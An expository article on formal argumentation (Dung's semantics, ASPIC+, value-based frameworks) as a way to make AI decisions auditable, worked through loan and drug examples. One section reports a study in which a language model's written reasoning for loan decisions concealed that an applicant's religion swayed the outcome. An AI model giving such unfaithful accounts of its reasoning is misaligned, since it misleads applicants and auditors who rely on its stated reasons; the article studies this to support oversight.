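# Formal argumentation frameworks as a basis for auditable AI decisions

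## What an auditor needs to know about an AI decision

Formal argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents reasoning as a graph. Each node is an argument for or against some claim or action, and each link shows that one argument opposes or supports another. A fixed rule then determines which arguments to accept. The field took its present form in 1995 with a paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. For most of its history people had to write the arguments by hand, but language models can now write them. Researchers have therefore proposed using these graphs to record an AI system's reasons, so that someone outside the system could check and correct them.

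### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide loan applications. The system refuses an applicant, and the bank explains in its letter that debt payments already take up 48% of the applicant's monthly income, which is above the bank's 45% limit.

The auditor might be a regulator, a court, the bank's own review team or an adviser acting for the applicant. To establish what happened, the auditor needs to know where the 48% came from, whether it is correct, and whether the system applied the 45% limit or something else in the file decided the outcome. The auditor also needs to know whether another applicant with the same figures would have got the same answer. To assess the limit itself, the auditor needs to know who set it, under what policy or law, and whether that policy allows an exception for someone who started a permanent job last month.

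*Beyond Explainability* (Henin and Le Métayer, 2022) calls the two kinds of answer explanation and justification. An explanation describes how the output came about, while a justification gives a reason why it is acceptable. On this account, the reason must come from outside the system, for instance from a legal or ethical norm. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) applies the distinction to a refusal much like this one. The explanation is that the debt ratio exceeds the threshold, and the justification is that lending above the threshold would breach the bank's responsible-lending policy, which protects applicants from debt they cannot afford. An applicant can dispute the facts (the bank has the wrong debt figure) or the norm (a rule on fair lending should override the bank's policy). If the figure is wrong, the explanation is still true, since the system did refuse because of the 48% on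 file, but the decision rested on a false premise.

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, keep the distinction but drop the requirement of an external norm. They treat a justification as an attempt to win the reasoned agreement of the person affected. They point out that this allows strategic justifications. Their example is a company that automatically rejects job applicants who live outside an affluent neighbourhood, and says that it hires locally to support the local economy. That reason is respectable, but the real one may be to keep out poorer or minority candidates. A good justification is therefore very weak evidence about how a decision was made, and an auditor who wants to know both how it was made and whether it can be justified has to establish them separately.

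### Language models and the reasons they write

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of numerical settings. Training on huge amounts of text tunes these settings so that the program predicts the next fragment of text. Given a loan file and an instruction to decide, the model produces its answer one fragment at a time. Each fragment takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and nobody can read the reason for a refusal from that arithmetic as they could from a lending rule.

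Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these "reasoning" systems as mainstream and links the method to much better results in hard mathematics, coding and science. Each new fragment of the chain depends on the text before it, and the steps often help the model reach an answer it would otherwise miss. But the chain of thought is itself an output of the same network, and a detail in the file can sway the answer without appearing in it. This limits its value to an auditor, even though it is the obvious thing to hand over because it is in plain language and looks like a list of reasons.

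Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reports what in fact produced the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that an explanation can have either property without the other, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. A reader is more likely to keep asking questions if the explanation is implausible.

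In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) describe a case much like that of the bank in this section. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, pairs of loan applications with identical finances but a different sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first application and approved the second. Its written reasoning never cited religion. It called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the first case and a weakness outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the second. Either explanation would look fine on its own. A single flipped pair might be chance, but over 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. An auditor reading individual files could not detect an effect this small.

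In this method, researchers change one detail and check whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons mention that detail. They need indirect tests like this because they cannot directly observe what drove an output. The tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

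### Contestable and auditable decisions

A decision is *contestable* if someone can challenge it by disputing its facts, its reasons or the weight given to them, and a successful challenge can change it. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink et al., 2022) uses the word more broadly, for systems that stay open to human intervention throughout their life, including during design.

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy lending system to show that the explanation a challenger needs depends on what they are challenging. The system treats a person who has a job and no career breaks as continuously employed, grants loans to continuously employed people, and refuses everyone else. An applicant refused because she took parental leave can object to the refusal itself without any explanation. To object to the step that treats parental leave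 as a break in employment, she has to be shown that step. A regulator who objects to requiring continuous employment of all applicants would need to see the whole model. If the applicant were told only that "career breaks" counted against her, she would have a weaker case, because she would not know how the system used that feature. Leofante and colleagues add that, besides an explanation, the challenger needs grounds, the two sides need a way to exchange them, and the system needs a means of redress.

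A letter telling the applicant to raise her income by 100 euros a month offers what the literature calls recourse, which is advice on how to succeed next time. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) explains that someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct, whereas someone contesting it thinks it wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that the source of a mistaken decision can lie beyond the model's internal logic. If a credit register has attached another person's debt to the applicant's name, the system may have reasoned correctly from incorrect data. Even a perfect account of its reasoning would not expose the mistake unless it also gave the debt figure and its source.

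A decision is *auditable* if an authorised person can reconstruct it from the records and verify it. This is close to the wording of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, systems that carry out chains of actions by themselves. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) break auditability into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. They treat compliance as undecidable if the log lacks a detail needed to check it, however many other events it contains. For example, if the bank's log shows that the system looked up the applicant's debts but omits the result, the auditor cannot check the 48%.

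The fifth question is hard to answer because cryptographic methods can show that nobody altered a log after it was written, but not that the log was complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) observes that by default an agent writes its own log and nothing else records each action. Much the same problem applies to an agent's reasons, and it is harder to solve there because an auditor rarely has an independent record of them to check.

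### What an argument graph adds

Three arguments are enough to show how a graph works. The first is that 48% of the applicant's income goes on debt, which supports the refusal. The second, which attacks the first, is that this figure is out of date because the applicant paid off a car loan in March. The third, which attacks the second, is that the lender's April statement shows a balance, so the car loan is still open.

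Nothing attacks the argument from the April statement, so it stands. It defeats the claim that the car loan has been repaid, which was the objection to the argument for refusal, so that argument stands too. Suppose the auditor then learns that the April statement belongs to another customer and deletes the argument based on it. Nothing now attacks the claim that the car loan has been repaid, so that claim defeats the argument based on the 48% figure, and the refusal no longer has a basis. Anyone can redo both calculations with pencil and paper. Larger systems add links of support and scores for the strength of each argument, which makes the calculation longer, but a second person can still repeat it.

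In systems that use language models, the model usually writes the arguments and the links between them, and a separate program computes what follows, always giving the same result for the same graph. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. The system recommends a drug because the symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, the program recomputes, and the recommendation may change. With a chain of thought, the physician could write an objection and ask the model to think again, but no fixed rule determines how the objection affects the answer.

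The survey *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes argument graphs that a system uses to make its decisions from graphs that researchers extract afterwards from another kind of model. An extracted graph may represent the original model completely or only approximately. If it is approximate, an auditor can recompute the graph correctly and still reach a decision that the system did not make.

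### Three audit questions

For any record of this kind an auditor can ask:

1. Does the recorded graph determine the decision?
2. Do its arguments and scores report what moved the model that wrote them?
3. Can a reader use it to find and correct errors?

These questions are independent, so a good answer to the first doesn't answer the others. Suppose the bank's system scores one argument for refusal and one for approval, from 0 to 1, and the stronger argument wins. For the first applicant, the model assigns 0.6 to "the debt ratio is too high" and 0.5 to "the repayment history is good", so the bank refuses the loan. The second applicant has identical finances, but a sentence about religion leads the model to raise the repayment score to 0.7, so the bank approves the loan. The graph determines both decisions exactly, but religion doesn't appear in it in either case. Arcuschin and colleagues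 tested free text, not graphs, so this example extrapolates from their result, but nothing in the arithmetic would prevent it, because the calculation begins only after the model has assigned the scores.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, reaches the same conclusion from studying decision records in general. Mechanical checks can establish that a record has the right form and is internally consistent, but not that it is true, since a false record can pass every check. Brandes used invented records, but that hardly affects this conclusion, because no check confined to the record can detect a mismatch between the record and what happened.

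The answers to these questions can differ in other ways too. A model might accurately list everything that influenced its decision but give no rule for combining the items, in which case the answer to the second question is yes and the answer to the first is no. A graph with four thousand arguments could determine the decision and report its causes accurately, yet be too large for anyone to follow. An applicant might also spot an error about her repaid car loan in a graph whose scores are unfaithful, and get it corrected. Whether the correction helps her depends on the first question. If the graph determines the decision, correcting it changes the decision, at least when the error was large enough to matter. If the graph only comments on a decision made elsewhere, the decision stays the same.

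Each question needs different evidence. Theory helps mainly with the first, because a proof can show that a rule yields exactly one result from a given graph, or that a new objection never strengthens its target, wherever the arguments came from. The second requires experiments on models. These are better at exposing unfaithful reasons than at confirming faithful ones, because experimenters can't test a detail they didn't think to vary. Comparisons with court judgments or clinical guidelines mostly measure whether the decisions are right. That is separate from all three questions, since a bank can apply a bad lending policy in an auditable way.

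The third question is about people, so answering it requires studies of users and of systems in daily use. Vasileiou and colleagues favour the approach but say the field still needs basic measurements: how easily people find and correct mistakes in such a graph, whether the corrections carry through to the conclusion, and whether checking the arguments takes longer than doing the work without them.

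## Theory: deciding which arguments stand

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave the general form of the calculation that settled the dispute over the car loan. Dung looked for an exact version of the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best" that a computer could apply. The theory depends only on which arguments attack which, not on their content. Because it assumes so little, it applies widely. Dung showed that its special cases include several older logics for reasoning with incomplete information, and the problem of pairing men and women so that no two people would rather be with each other than with their partners.

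### Dung's definitions

An argumentation framework is a pair, made up of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. Attacks have a direction, so B can attack A without A attacking B. A small medical framework might contain three arguments:

- A: give the patient drug X.
- B: the patient has a contraindication, meaning a condition that makes drug X unsafe.
- C: a later test ruled that condition out.

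B attacks A, and C attacks B.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks itself or another member. {A, C} is conflict-free, but {A, B} is not because B attacks A. A set *defends* an argument if every attacker of that argument is attacked by some member of the set. {C} defends A, because B is the only attacker of A and C attacks B. Every set, even the empty one, defends an argument that has no attackers. A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. {A} is not admissible, because A does not attack B.

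The *characteristic function*, F, takes a set of arguments and returns all the arguments which that set defends. To find the grounded extension of a finite framework, one applies F to the empty set, then applies it to the result, and carries on until nothing changes:

- F(∅) = {C}, because only C has no attackers.
- F({C}) = {A, C}, because C defends A against B.
- F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the calculation stops.

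The grounded extension is {A, C}, so the recommendation of drug X stands. Dung defines the grounded extension as the least fixed point of F, which is the smallest set that F returns unchanged.

The survey *Logical theories and abstract argumentation* describes an equivalent method that uses labels. An argument is "in" if all its attackers are "out", "out" if at least one attacker is "in", and "undecided" otherwise. Several labellings of the same graph can meet these conditions, and the grounded labelling is the one with the fewest arguments labelled "in".

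### Two drugs in competition

Suppose we add a fourth argument, D, for giving drug Y instead. The patient should get only one of the drugs, so A and D attack each other. F(∅) is still {C}, but F({C}) is now {C} as well, because C defends A against B but not against D. The grounded extension is therefore {C}, which leaves both drugs undecided.

Dung's *preferred* semantics is less cautious. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. {A, C} qualifies because A and D attack each other, so A defends itself against D. {C, D} qualifies for the same reason. The graph therefore has two preferred extensions, one supporting drug X and the other drug Y. Both are also *stable*, meaning they are conflict-free and attack every argument they leave out.

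The log entry "drug X accepted" could therefore be right under preferred semantics and wrong under grounded semantics, so an audit record has to include the semantics used. For preferred semantics, it also has to include whether an argument must belong to every preferred extension (*sceptical* acceptance) or to at least one (*credulous* acceptance). Here, both drugs are accepted credulously but not sceptically. If the system went on to prescribe drug X, the choice depended on something outside this graph, perhaps a ranking of values or a programmer's tie-break, and the auditor needs to see that too.

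Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics can also differ from grounded acceptance. Suppose both drugs require a follow-up visit. A and D then each attack a proposal to discharge the patient for good, which itself attacks a proposal to book a visit. Both preferred extensions contain the proposal to book a visit, since the patient needs one whichever drug the physician picks. The grounded extension doesn't contain it, because neither A nor D is in that extension to defend it.

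Stable semantics has a different problem, since some graphs have no stable extension. Suppose the argument for drug X attacks the argument for drug Y, which attacks the argument for drug Z, which attacks the argument for X. No set of these arguments is both conflict-free and able to attack every argument outside it. The only preferred extension is the empty set. Dung argued that this need not mean the graph is wrong, since the situation it describes may have no stable solution, but a system that requires a stable extension would still return nothing.

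These differences arise only when attacks form a cycle. Dung proved that if a finite graph has no cycle, its grounded extension is also its only preferred extension and its only stable one. The loan dispute had no cycle, so any of the three rules would have given the same answer. But a choice between mutually exclusive options usually creates a cycle, as it did with drugs X and Y.

### The cost of the calculation

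Finding the grounded extension takes little computation. Every round except the last adds at least one argument, so a graph with 1,000 arguments needs at most about 1,000 rounds. Each round takes two passes through the list of attacks, so a graph with 5,000 attacks needs about ten million simple steps at worst. Better methods need far fewer.

Preferred extensions can be much more expensive, partly because there can be so many of them. Twenty separate pairs of mutually attacking arguments contain only 40 arguments, but they have 2²⁰ preferred extensions, just over a million. The standard results for finite graphs are:

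| Semantics | Number of extensions | Cost of deciding whether an argument is in at least one | Cost of deciding whether it is in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | exactly one | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Preferred | one or more | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stable | possibly none | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. For the other entries, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

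A "yes" answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check once someone has found it, which suits auditing. To prove that drug X belongs to some preferred extension, a system only has to show one admissible set that contains it, since Dung proved that every admissible set lies inside a preferred extension. The auditor can check that set quickly even if the system took hours to find it. Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is harder to audit. Even a "no" is hard to check, because the counterexample is a preferred extension without the argument, and confirming that it is preferred requires ruling out every larger admissible set. A system designer who expects outside audits therefore has a practical reason to use grounded semantics, though it leaves more cases undecided.

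### Explaining why an argument stands

A *dispute tree* shows why the argument for drug X was accepted, which a list of accepted arguments doesn't. It sets out the calculation as an exchange between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent puts argument A at the root. The opponent replies with every argument that attacks A, each on its own branch, and the proponent must counterattack each one. The survey *Argumentative XAI* illustrates how such a tree can provide the text of a short dialogue.

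In the example with three arguments, the opponent plays B, the proponent answers with C, and the opponent has no reply. Once drug Y is in the graph, the opponent can also play D. The proponent can answer D only with A, the opponent can then play D again, and the exchange can repeat forever. Grounded semantics requires the exchange to end, so A fails. Preferred semantics lets the proponent repeat arguments, as long as the two sides never use the same one, so A succeeds.

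Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, define explanations as sets of relevant arguments. To explain why an argument is accepted, they list the accepted arguments that defend it, directly or through a chain. To explain why an argument is not accepted, they list the direct and indirect attackers that no accepted argument attacks. In the example with two drugs, the grounded explanation for not accepting drug X is D alone. A physician learns from this that the contraindication is no longer an obstacle and that the decision depends on the comparison with drug Y.

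The full set of defenders can be large, so Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, look for its essential members. An argument is *sufficient* for accepting A if A needs no other argument to stand, and *necessary* if A can never stand without it. With one test on file, C is both. If a second test also ruled out the contraindication, each test would be sufficient and neither would be necessary, so someone contesting the decision could not change the recommendation by discrediting only one of them.

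Borg and Bex point out that the answer can change once the arguments' premises are visible. If both tests used the same blood sample, the claim that the sample came from this patient is necessary even though neither test is. A graph with a single node for each test doesn't show this shared premise.

### Arguments with premises and rules

ASPIC+, which grew out of a 2004–2007 European research project, is the best-known method for building arguments out of smaller parts. Its user supplies premises and rules (Modgil and Prakken, *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, 2013). Premises are either axioms, which no argument can attack, or ordinary premises, which can be attacked. Rules are either *strict*, so that the conclusion follows without exception, or *defeasible*, so that it follows unless there is a reason to think otherwise. An argument is a tree that starts from premises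 and applies rules to reach a conclusion.

Suppose that the contraindication in B is an allergy. The patient's file contains a note of an allergy to drug X, patients with such a note are usually allergic, and so this patient is allergic. There are three ways to attack this:

- To *undermine* it is to attack an ordinary premise, for example by showing that the note belongs in another patient's file.
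- To *rebut* it is to argue for the opposite of a conclusion that a defeasible rule produced. A later test that shows no allergy does this.
- To *undercut* it is to attack the step from premise to conclusion. Perhaps the note records a childhood rash, and notes of that kind are a poor guide. This leaves open whether the patient is allergic.

In Modgil and Prakken's example of an undercut, a witness named Jan reports meeting John, a suspect in a London robbery, in Amsterdam on the morning of the robbery. Jan turns out to be John's friend. This removes the reason for relying on Jan's report, but doesn't establish where John was. A strict rule can't be undercut, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to find fault with something earlier in the argument.

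ASPIC+ also lets the user rank arguments by strength. An attempt to undermine or rebut an argument fails if the target is stronger than the attacker, while an undercut succeeds regardless of strength. The successful attacks form an ordinary Dung graph, and the calculation then proceeds as before.

### Conclusions that contradict each other

*On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* (Caminada and Amgoud, 2007) found that several published systems could accept arguments whose conclusions cannot all be true. In its example, John wears what looks like a wedding ring, so he is presumably married. He also often stays out late with his friends, so he is presumably a bachelor. Under two strict rules, a married man has a wife and a bachelor has none.

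In an early version of ASPIC, the argument that John has a wife and the argument that he has none attack each other, so the grounded extension accepts neither. But it accepts both the argument that he is married and the argument that he is a bachelor, because nothing attacks either one. A user who applied the strict rules to these conclusions would infer that John both has a wife and has none.

Caminada and Amgoud proposed three postulates that any such system should satisfy. *Direct consistency* means that the accepted conclusions never include both a statement and its negation. *Closure* means that whatever follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules is also accepted. *Indirect consistency* means that applying the strict rules to the accepted conclusions never produces a contradiction. The output about John is directly consistent but fails the other two postulates.

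Their repair adds the reversed form of each strict rule, so that a man without a wife is not married and a man with a wife is not a bachelor. The arguments that John is a bachelor and that he is married now each yield an attack on the other, so the grounded extension keeps only the facts about the ring and the late nights. Caminada and Amgoud proved that this repair satisfies all three postulates for grounded semantics, as long as the strict rules don't contradict each other. For preferred semantics, the system must also allow rebuttals only against conclusions that come directly from a defeasible rule. Adding every rule that classical logic permits would let two conflicting arguments combine into an attack on an unrelated argument, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

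*Rationality Postulates* (Caminada, 2017) gives an example closer to an organisation's decisions, in which a budget covers any two of three products but not all three. No two of the purchases conflict, so a graph that records only conflicts between pairs of arguments could allow all three, which would exceed the budget. If the record includes the budget as a strict rule, along with the rule's reversed forms, the reasons for buying any two of the products combine into an argument against buying the third.

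### The objection from abstraction

In *Abstraction in Argumentation* (2018), Prakken and de Winter criticised researchers' common habit of drawing a graph directly from an example in ordinary language, without first working out what the arguments consist of. In one of their examples, Tom proposes a hike, and Ben objects that clouds are a sign of rain. Tom replies that the clouds are only morning mist and the day will be sunny. Dan disagrees about the mist but adds that these clouds won't grow, so it will stay dry and they can go.

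An earlier paper drew this as a chain in which Dan's argument attacks Tom's reply, Tom's reply attacks Ben's objection, and Ben's objection attacks the hike. By Dung's rules, Dan's argument stands, Tom's reply falls, Ben's objection stands, and the hike is off. Yet Dan, who spoke last, was in favour of going. The paper concluded that attacks alone were not enough and added support links.

Prakken and de Winter attribute the problem to how the graph was drawn. They rebuild the conversation in ASPIC+, where the arguments for rain, for sun and for dry cloud conflict with one another. The hike is then credulously but not sceptically acceptable, which is reasonable when nobody has established what the weather will be.

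The drug example has the same weakness, because the test attacks the contraindication but not the reverse. If the note in the file is a reason to think the patient is allergic, and the test is a reason to think the opposite, each rebuts the other. Unless something ranks the test above the note, the grounded extension accepts neither, and the recommendation of drug X becomes undecided. Whoever draws the arrow in only one direction assumes that the test is the better evidence. That may well be true, but a reader can't see the assumption in the graph. Prakken and de Winter find a similar ambiguity in an example about a car battery, where treating the premises as open to dispute turns one-way attacks into mutual ones and changes the verdict.

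This objection has some force when a language model draws the whole graph from ordinary text in one step. An auditor can recompute the verdict from such a graph but has nothing from which to derive the arrows.

In structured argumentation, if the record contains the premises, rules and rankings, a program can work out the attacks from them, and the auditor can check what each arrow attacks and why the attack succeeded. Prakken and de Winter want researchers to use abstract graphs together with an account of what the arguments contain, and they note that in real applications the original arguments are always available to inspect. Prakken has also argued that intuitions about concrete examples can help to validate a structured theory of argument but not an abstract one.

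The reply is a good one, but structured records are longer and take more work to produce. ASPIC+ also leaves its user to choose the axioms, rules and rankings. Someone still has to judge that a test outranks a note, but this judgment now appears in the record, where a physician can dispute it.

### Same graph, same verdict

Dung proved that every framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension. Two auditors who apply the same semantics to the same graph therefore get the same result. If the graph comes from a structured record that meets Caminada and Amgoud's conditions, they also know that the accepted conclusions don't contradict each other. This answers the first audit question, provided the system acts on the result.

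The theorems don't prove that the graph is complete. Suppose we add an argument E, that the laboratory ran the test in C on another patient's blood. E attacks C, so the grounded extension of the original example changes from {A, C} to {B, E}, and the recommendation of drug X no longer stands. Like Brandes's false records, a record with only A, B and C would pass every check, because the graph doesn't show that an argument is missing. Since the side that makes the last argument wins, the writer of the record can decide a case by choosing where to stop.

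Deciding which arguments stand does not establish that their premises are true. If a hospital's system stores "the patient is not allergic" as an axiom, no argument in the framework can attack it. A physician who knows the patient is allergic would have to get someone to change the knowledge base, because adding an objection to the graph would have no effect.

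## Theory: arguing about what to do

When two drugs were alternatives for the same patient, grounded semantics accepted neither and preferred semantics allowed either one, but the physician still has to prescribe something. More facts may not help, because the choice can depend on whether a quick recovery matters more than a low risk of side effects, and physicians who agree on every fact can disagree about that.

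Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, explain this with an idea from the philosopher John Searle. Beliefs have to fit the world, and there is only one world, so people who disagree about whether the patient is allergic can't all be right. When people choose an action, they try to make the world fit what they want, and they can want different things without making a mistake. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), gives the example of a dispute in which one side wants to raise taxes to promote equality and the other wants to cut them to promote enterprise. Each side accepts the other's predictions and agrees that equality and enterprise are both good, so they disagree only about which is worth more.

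Dung's framework doesn't account for how much a person cares about each option, because an attack from an accepted argument always succeeds. Suppose Sarah can't afford both a holiday and a new car. The argument for the car attacks the argument for the holiday, but if she cares more about the holiday, she can ignore the attack and keep her old car.

### From goals to values

A textbook example of reasoning about action is "I have to be in London at 4.15, the 2.30 train will get me there, so I'll catch the 2.30." Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006) point out in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* that someone can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. There may be a better way to get there, the journey may prevent something more worthwhile, or it may have a bad consequence that the argument omits.

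Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, therefore treated such reasoning as a presumption, which holds until someone raises a question that it can't answer. His 1996 scheme for practical reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

- Agent *a* has goal G.
- Action A is sufficient to achieve G.
- So *a* ought to do A.

A variant replaces "sufficient" with "necessary". Walton attached four critical questions: Are there other ways to achieve G? Is A possible? Does *a* have other goals that matter here? Does A have other consequences that matter?

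Atkinson and colleagues found the word "goal" ambiguous. In their example, someone in Liverpool plans to catch a train to London to say goodbye to a friend who is leaving for Australia. The goal could be to reach London in time, to see the friend, or to do what friendship requires. The alternatives to the train depend on which it is. To reach London he could drive, to see the friend he could go straight to Heathrow, and for the sake of the friendship a phone call and an apology might do. Their own scheme separates the three:

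- In circumstances R,
- do action A,
- to reach circumstances S,
- which realise goal G,
- which promotes value V.

S is everything that will be true after the action, G is the part of S that the agent wants, and V is why the agent wants it. A value in this sense is a good such as life or privacy, not a number. For the refused loan, R would include the 48% debt ratio, A is the refusal, G is that the applicant takes on no debt she can't repay, and V is the protection of borrowers.

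### Seventeen critical questions

With the goal split up, Walton's four questions become sixteen in the 2006 paper. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, added a seventeenth, about what other people will do. Grouped by what they challenge, they are:

| What the question challenges | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| The facts | Are the circumstances as described? Could they be? Is the action possible? |
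| The effects | Will the action have these consequences? Will they include the goal? Are the consequences possible? Is the goal possible? Will other people do their part? |
| The choice among alternatives | Could another action have the same consequences? Achieve the same goal? Promote the same value? Does this action rule out one that would promote a different value? |
| The side effects | Does the action also harm the value it should promote? Does it harm another value? Does it promote another value? |
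| The values | Does the goal promote this value? Is the value a legitimate one? |

Each unfavourable answer becomes an attack on the original argument. "The debt ratio is 39%, not 48%" attacks the argument for refusing the loan, and so does "refusal won't keep her out of debt, because she will borrow from a more expensive lender". Someone who proposes a smaller loan puts forward a rival argument. The two arguments attack each other because the bank can't both refuse the loan and offer a smaller one.

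If an action has a harmful side effect, a negative version of the scheme gives an argument against the action because it would demote some value. The applicant might say that a refusal will make her lose the flat she is about to buy. Supporters of the refusal can accept this and still hold that protecting borrowers matters more.

A "yes" to the question about promoting another value casts doubt on the reason given for the action, not on the action itself. If refusing the loan also protects the bank's profits, protecting them may be the real reason for the refusal.

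### A map of actions and consequences

To state the questions exactly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon used Wooldridge and van der Hoek's *action-based alternating transition system*, which lists the possible states of the world, the agents, and the actions open to each agent in each state. A joint action j contains one action from each agent, because the result of one agent's action can depend on what the others do. The function τ(q, j) gives the state that follows when the agents perform j in state q. Atkinson and Bench-Capon added a function δ(q, q′, v), which is +, − or = according to whether the move from q to q′ promotes value v, demotes it or leaves it unchanged.

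Their main worked example comes from a debate between the legal theorists Coleman and Christie. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will soon die without it. Carla, also a diabetic, has some in her house, which Hal has no permission to enter. The question is whether he may take it and whether he must pay her.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* describes Hal and Carla by whether each has insulin, has money and is alive. Anyone with insulin is alive, so there are six possible combinations for each person and 36 states for the pair. The four values are Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's freedom and Carla's freedom. Freedom means the ability to act, and a person loses it by running out of money.

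Suppose Hal has money and Carla has none. If he does nothing, he dies, so that move carries a minus for his life. If he takes the insulin, both are alive for the moment. He can then pay for a replacement, which uses up his money and carries a minus for his freedom, or keep the money, in which case Carla dies.

A program can check many of the critical questions using this map. For example, it can tell whether an action harms another value by looking for a minus on the move. But taking the insulin has no minus, because Carla dies one move later. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that their original scheme considers only the next state, and they propose new schemes that look further ahead. The insulin analysis avoids this problem by combining taking the insulin and then paying into a single course of action. A log therefore has to include how many moves ahead the system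 looked, since a check that stopped after one move would have found nothing wrong with taking the insulin and keeping the money.

### Rankings that decide which attacks succeed

Bench-Capon's value-based argumentation framework extends Dung's arguments and attacks with a set of values, a function that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of *audiences*, each of which is a ranking of the values. Argument X *defeats* argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank Y's value above X's. An attack between arguments with the same value therefore always succeeds. Statements of fact get a special value, truth, which every audience must rank highest, so no audience can dismiss a fact by preferring another value.

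Deleting the attacks that fail for a given audience leaves an ordinary Dung graph. Bench-Capon proved that this graph has exactly one preferred extension if the original contained no cycle of arguments all sharing one value. Any other cycle contains at least two values, so somewhere in it an argument with a lower-ranked value attacks one with a higher-ranked value. That attack fails, which breaks the cycle, so a program can use the quick calculation for grounded extensions. If the argument for drug X promotes quick recovery and the argument for drug Y promotes low risk, either ranking of the two values settles the choice.

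In the case where Hal has money and Carla has none, four arguments decide the outcome:

- **Take**: Hal should take the insulin, or he will die. (Hal's life)
- **Leave**: Hal should leave it, because Carla can't afford more and would die. (Carla's life)
- **Pay**: Hal should take it and pay Carla, so that she can replace it. (Carla's life)
- **Keep**: Hal shouldn't pay, because he would have no money left. (Hal's freedom)

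Leave attacks Take, Pay attacks Leave, and Keep attacks Pay. The full analysis has thirteen arguments, but the other nine make no difference with these facts and the two rankings below. Both rankings put Hal's life first and Carla's freedom last. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *self-interested* ranking puts Carla's life above Hal's freedom, while their *selfish* ranking reverses those two.

| | Self-interested ranking | Selfish ranking |
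|---|---|---|
| Keep attacks Pay | Fails, because Carla's life ranks above Hal's freedom | Succeeds |
| Pay attacks Leave | Succeeds, because both concern Carla's life | No effect, because Pay has fallen |
| Leave attacks Take | No effect, because Leave has fallen | Fails, because Hal's life ranks above Carla's |
| Accepted arguments | Keep, Pay, Take | Keep, Leave, Take |
| What Hal does | Takes the insulin and pays | Takes the insulin and doesn't pay, so Carla dies |

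In each column, one of the accepted arguments opposes what Hal does. Under the selfish ranking, no argument defeats Leave, so it stays in the extension with Take. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call such an argument *ineffective*, meaning that it is still accepted but its attack has failed and Hal does not act on it.

### What the log would have to contain

The two outcomes differ because two neighbouring values changed places, which an auditor could easily miss. A log that listed only the accepted arguments would include both Take and Leave, but not the reason Hal followed one of them. A log that kept only the Dung graph left after the deletions would be worse, because it would also omit Leave's attack on Take.

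The log therefore needs all four arguments with the value assigned to each, all three attacks including the failed ones, and the ranking. It also needs what Hal assumed and what he didn't know. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that Hal can't tell whether Carla has money. If she does, she can replace the insulin herself, and a ranking that treats the two people equally lets him choose whether to pay. They conclude that he should pay because she may have none. If the log didn't record his uncertainty, an auditor who later learned that Carla was rich might wrongly treat his payment as a mistake.

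With that record, the auditor can swap two values, repeat the calculation and see whether the action changes. Dunne and Bench-Capon studied pairs of values that are *critical* for an argument, meaning that some audience that ranks the pair one way accepts the argument, but no audience that ranks it the other way does. Carla's life and Hal's freedom are such a pair for Pay. A log could list the critical pairs so that a reader could see at once where the decision was open to dispute.

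Checking every ranking is harder. Deciding whether an argument is accepted under at least one ranking is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is accepted under all of them is coNP-complete. Four values have 24 possible rankings, but ten have about 3.6 million. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve few values, often just two.

Sometimes the ranking of values makes no difference. In Bench-Capon's simpler version of the insulin case, the only values are life and property. Carla's property rights are an objection to the argument that Hal may take her insulin to save his life, and compensating her answers it. The arguments for taking the insulin and for compensating her are accepted under either ranking. Christie objected that Hal has no duty to pay, because nobody should die because they are poor. His argument is based on life, so it defeats the argument for compensation unless property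 ranks above life, but Hal may still take the insulin under either ranking.

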